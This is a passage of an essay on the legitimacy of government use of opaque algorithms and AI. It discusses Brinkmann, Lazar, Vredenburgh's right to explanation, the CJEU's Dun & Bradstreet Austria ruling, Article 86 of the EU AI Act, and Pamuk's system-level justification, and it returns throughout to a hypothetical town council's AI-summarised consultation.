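Another of Brinkmann's examples conflicts more directly with Lazar's view. A radical feminist government that sets out to dismantle a patriarchal society may have the right to rule even though some people raised in that society can't come to see that it does. Lazar could exclude them by saying only reasonably competent citizens count. But Brinkmann warns that limiting the audience to "reasonable" people either assumes what it is supposed to prove or achieves little, because Smith's tutors are reasonable people in the ordinary sense.

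The example still differs from a government that uses opaque AI. The feminist government can publish all its rules and reasons, and its opponents' own prejudices prevent them from seeing its legitimacy. A council that relies on a summary it can't vouch for is itself making its legitimacy hard to see. Lazar's requirement would hold despite Brinkmann's example if he restated it as a duty on those in power to give people what they would need to judge, even if some then judge badly.

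Brinkmann also considers the more modest proposal that legitimacy should be as easy to recognise as possible. He replies that transparency should not always come first, because that would favour crude theories of legitimacy over better but more complicated ones. Once people accept that some opacity is tolerable, they have to weigh it against other things, including how good the decisions are.

### Better decisions or clearer ones?

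*Instrumentalists* about legitimacy think that power should go wherever it will do the most good. Critics often object that ordinary people may be unable to tell where that is. Brinkmann points out that this objection loses its force if legitimacy can be hard to recognize on other theories too. An instrumentalist can then ask why anyone should prefer a clear decision to a better one. Most patients would choose a treatment that works, even if nobody knows why, over a less effective one that doctors can explain.

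The choice is often less stark than this, because clear reasons can make decisions better. Suppose a benefits office receives 100,000 valid claims a year. An opaque model wrongly refuses 3,000 of them, and a simpler model, whose rules the office can state, wrongly refuses 4,000. People who know why they were refused can appeal more effectively. If half of those wrongly refused by the simpler model win their appeals, 2,000 people remain without the money. If only one in ten win under the opaque model, 2,700 remain without it. The office should then choose the simpler model even if it cares only about results.

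The case for the simpler model is weaker if the opaque one is much more accurate. If the opaque model wrongly refuses only 1,000 people and a tenth of them win their appeals, 900 go without money they are owed. Using the simpler model instead would deprive 1,100 more people of that money, and they could fairly ask how its clarity had helped them.

Lazar answers that good results are not all that matters, because people under a wise and kind dictator still have good reason to overthrow him. Lazar also argues that illegitimate power is unlikely to be used wisely in the long run. These arguments are persuasive about who should rule, but less so about an elected government that picks the more accurate model, publishes its error rates and can withdraw it, because voters keep the power that a dictator would take from them.

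His comparison with medicine is more useful. Patients can reasonably accept a mysterious treatment because trials have measured how well it works, they have grounds to trust their doctors, and their doctors want the same outcome they do. Governments' use of AI often lacks all three. A benefits office can at least measure its errors, as long as someone can establish the right answer to a sample of claims. But its interests may conflict with claimants' interests, especially if the government wants to save money, as Australia's did when it introduced Robodebt.

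The town's consultation also fails the first test. The instrumentalist's argument is weakest for the kind of question on which the town used AI, because nobody can run a trial to find out which service residents ought to have lost. The council therefore can't defend an unexplained summary by saying that it leads to better decisions.

### A right to reasons

Lazar's explanations are owed mainly to the community, but people who have lost their jobs or benefits need explanations for themselves. Vredenburgh (2022) argues in *The Right to Explanation* that they have a right to them. Her argument starts from what she calls *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to tell decision-makers about one's interests and values, follow an institution's rules to reach one's own goals, and get mistakes corrected.

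1. A right is justified if it is needed to protect an important and widespread interest from a standing threat, at a cost that nobody could reasonably reject.
2. People have such an interest in informed self-advocacy within hierarchical institutions that they can't realistically avoid.
3. Opaque algorithms and complicated rules threaten it.
4. People need explanations to protect it.
5. Institutions can provide those explanations at a tolerable cost.
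6. So people have a right to explanation.

The argument applies to any opaque institution, with or without AI. Vredenburgh's first example is Josef K. in Kafka's novel *The Trial*, who never learns what crime he is accused of. Her second is Washington, D.C., which in 2009 introduced a system that scored teachers and helped decide whom to dismiss. The system's model was complex, its owner kept it secret, and the dismissed teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs.

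Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations because evidence of unfairness may not be enough for them to contest a decision. Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified for all of them, but every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer who could see what the score might mean, filed a complaint of discrimination. Most applicants with the same evidence would not have known they had grounds to complain. To contest the decision, they would need to know why the employer thought the test was relevant.

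An explanation detailed enough to be accurate may be too complicated to use, while a simple one may mislead. Tailoring explanations to each person's needs would be very expensive. Vredenburgh proposes that institutions describe their rules in general terms, give the main reasons for them, and provide free experts and advocates to help people apply the rules to their own cases. Indiana lost similar help when it automated its welfare system. People received notices of "failure to cooperate" and had no caseworker to tell them which document or signature was missing.

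Vredenburgh uses Robodebt to show that a general description can be enough. Once campaigners had explained how the government averaged people's incomes, many could see what was wrong with their own debts. But people who understood the method still needed old payslips as proof, and the scheme continued. She accepts that an explanation is useless without an appeals process that can act on it.

How much people are owed depends on the stakes. If a system imposes serious harm or decides who gets something they are entitled to, she would rule out procedures so opaque that people can't learn how to comply with the rules. If it distributes benefits that people compete for, such as jobs, more abstract explanations may be enough, and the free expert could be an AI system.

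The cleaner's case fits this scheme awkwardly, because no official made a decision about her in particular and there was no rule she could have followed to keep the bus. But the first of the three abilities, making her interests known to decision-makers, was at stake. Vredenburgh argues that when officials ask for comments on a new rule, they should explain the rule and the main reasons for it, because otherwise people can't respond sensibly. The same reasoning seems to apply to what happens after the comments arrive, since residents can't represent their interests well if they don't know that the council's model is likely to drop a point that few people make.

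### A refused phone contract

European law already gives people a limited right to an explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union set out what that phrase requires.

An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the Court calls CK because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. When she asked why, she received information suggesting that her credit was very good. The firm told her only that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. It refused to say more, on the grounds that its method was a trade secret.

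In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the firm had broken the law by not giving her meaningful information, or at least by not properly explaining why it couldn't. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then decided that the firm had already told her enough. CK went back to court, and the judges asked an expert what the firm should disclose. The expert's list included the data about her, the mathematical formula, and the value the firm had assigned her for each factor. The expert also wanted the firm to list scores it had calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answer.

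The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to her data. She must be able to understand which of her personal data it had used. The firm must also explain why the unfavourable result differed from the favourable one it had sent her. A company must give this explanation even if its system is complicated.

The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so a company can't meet the duty just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. The Court reasoned that people have a right to give their point of view and contest an automated decision, and they can't do that well unless they understand the reasons for it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data about them would have changed the result.

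Suppose a firm gives applicants 10 points for each year at their current address and 30 points for living in certain districts, and requires 100 points. The firm tells an applicant with 80 points that two more years at her address would have been enough. She can use that more easily than a formula, but it leaves out that living in a favoured district would also have been enough, and she might strongly object to a score that depends on where she lives. To meet the Court's general standard, the firm should also tell her that it used her district.

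The Court also held that trade secrecy does not automatically justify withholding an explanation. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian law that generally denied people access whenever it would endanger a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. Review by an authority or court resembles Lazar's solution for military secrets, in which someone trustworthy checks what the public can't.

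CK's case also shows that a right may be of little use to people who have no help enforcing it. The Court ruled more than five years after she had won in Austria, and it sent the dispute over a €10 contract back to the court in Vienna. Few people would pursue a case for so long, which supports Vredenburgh's call for free advocates.

The right applies only to decisions based *solely* on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It would not help the cleaner, because councillors made the decision by vote.

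Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further in one respect, because it covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of an AI system's output. If such a decision has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation that used the system for an explanation. The organisation must then explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

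It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The July 2026 amendment postponed the main rules for these high-risk systems until December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so read literally, it may have applied since August 2026. But it depends on the Act's definition of high-risk systems, which appears to be among the postponed rules, so people may have to wait until December 2027 to use it. Even then, it probably won't cover a model that summarises a budget consultation.

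### Explanations for the public

In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk (2025) argues that explaining decisions to individuals can leave them more dependent than before. She criticises two common kinds of explanation. The first, which the Court of Justice suggested, tells people what they would have to change to get a different result. The second discloses how the model works.

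Pamuk grants that the first kind helps people get what they want, but it also lets the state direct their lives. For example, a child protection system might tell parents what they must do to get their child back. It might advise them to keep appointments, but also to give up alcohol or move house. Following this advice gives the parents some power over the outcome, but they don't understand the system and can't question the connection between these steps and the result. With so much at stake, they have little choice but to obey. Whoever designs the system also decides which of the possible changes to mention.

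Disclosing how a model works creates a different dependence, on the experts who interpret it. Engineers often explain a complex model by building a simpler one that imitates it and checking which factors seem to matter. The simple model may be a poor copy, and most people couldn't interpret the result anyway. The experts they have to rely on often work for the company that built the system, and can choose what to emphasise and what to leave out. The experiment with MIT Solve's screeners suggested that an explanation can also persuade people without improving their decisions.

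The free experts Vredenburgh proposes would reduce this problem if they were independent. But she would have decision-makers provide them, and an adviser paid by the benefits office may be reluctant to tell claimants that the office is wrong. A trade union representative, whom she also mentions, is more clearly loyal to the people they advise.

Pamuk instead proposes a *system-level justification*, in which officials would explain in public why they set up a system, what they designed it to achieve, how well it does so, and who gains or loses from it. They would have to defend these choices by appealing to political values, in places such as parliaments, public hearings and the press, where people can argue back and penalise them. The public would not need to understand the model, but officials would have to take responsibility for decisions they might otherwise attribute to it.

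One of Pamuk's examples is the US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" policy, announced in March 2025, which uses AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups. In the first month and a half, 1,400 visas were reportedly cancelled. If the government told a student which phrases led it to cancel her visa, others would learn to avoid them, so the explanation itself would restrict free speech. A list of the phrases the model weights most heavily would raise suspicions that only experts could investigate. She would rather have the government explain how it defined support for terrorism, whose posts it used to train the system, and how many mistaken cancellations it would accept to avoid missing a real sympathiser. People could dispute those answers without technical knowledge.

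Her main success story comes from Britain. In 2020 the pandemic forced the government to cancel school-leaving exams, and an algorithm estimated grades partly from each school's past results. Almost 40 per cent of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. The government explained that it had wanted to keep grades in line with earlier years. After public protests, the head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department resigned.

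Pamuk credits the government's explanation with letting people trace the unfair results to particular choices. The explanation probably helped, but the case is weak evidence for her proposal. Hundreds of thousands of students learned their grades at the same time and could compare them with their teachers' predictions, so they might have protested without any explanation. The algorithm was also a set of fixed rules rather than a model trained on data.

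A child welfare system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is a harder case. It calculates the risk that a child will be mistreated, and staff use the score to help decide which reports to investigate. The county has been unusually open about the system and paid for outside evaluations, but researchers still disagree about whether it is biased against Black or poor families. Pamuk says officials have never publicly defended the trade-offs they made, and she is right that experts can't settle those for everyone else. But the researchers also disagree about the facts, and people could not learn from a public hearing who had measured the bias correctly.

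Pamuk presents her view as an alternative to Lazar's, which she thinks is too concerned with legal procedure. She argues that the exam algorithm met his conditions because the government had authorised it, it followed rules, and it didn't discriminate on any legally prohibited ground. Their views are closer than this suggests, since Lazar also thinks that explanations are owed mainly to the community and can concern a whole system, and he wants officials to reveal the value judgements in its design. A larger difference is that Lazar wants people to be able to check whether officials kept to the standards, while Pamuk wants people to argue about what the standards should be.

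In the town, a system-level justification would require the council to explain why it asked for "the main concerns" instead of "every concern", and to publish which groups' comments the summary left out. The cleaner might then learn that the model had left out the comments of all twenty night workers, which she could not have learned from an explanation of what happened to her own comment. The night workers could then demand a new summary together before the vote.

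But twenty people are a small minority of the town. The other residents might hear the council's reasons, decide that a short summary was worth the occasional omission, and re-elect everyone responsible. Pamuk's method would have worked as intended, but the night workers would still need an individual right to an answer, and someone independent to help them use it.
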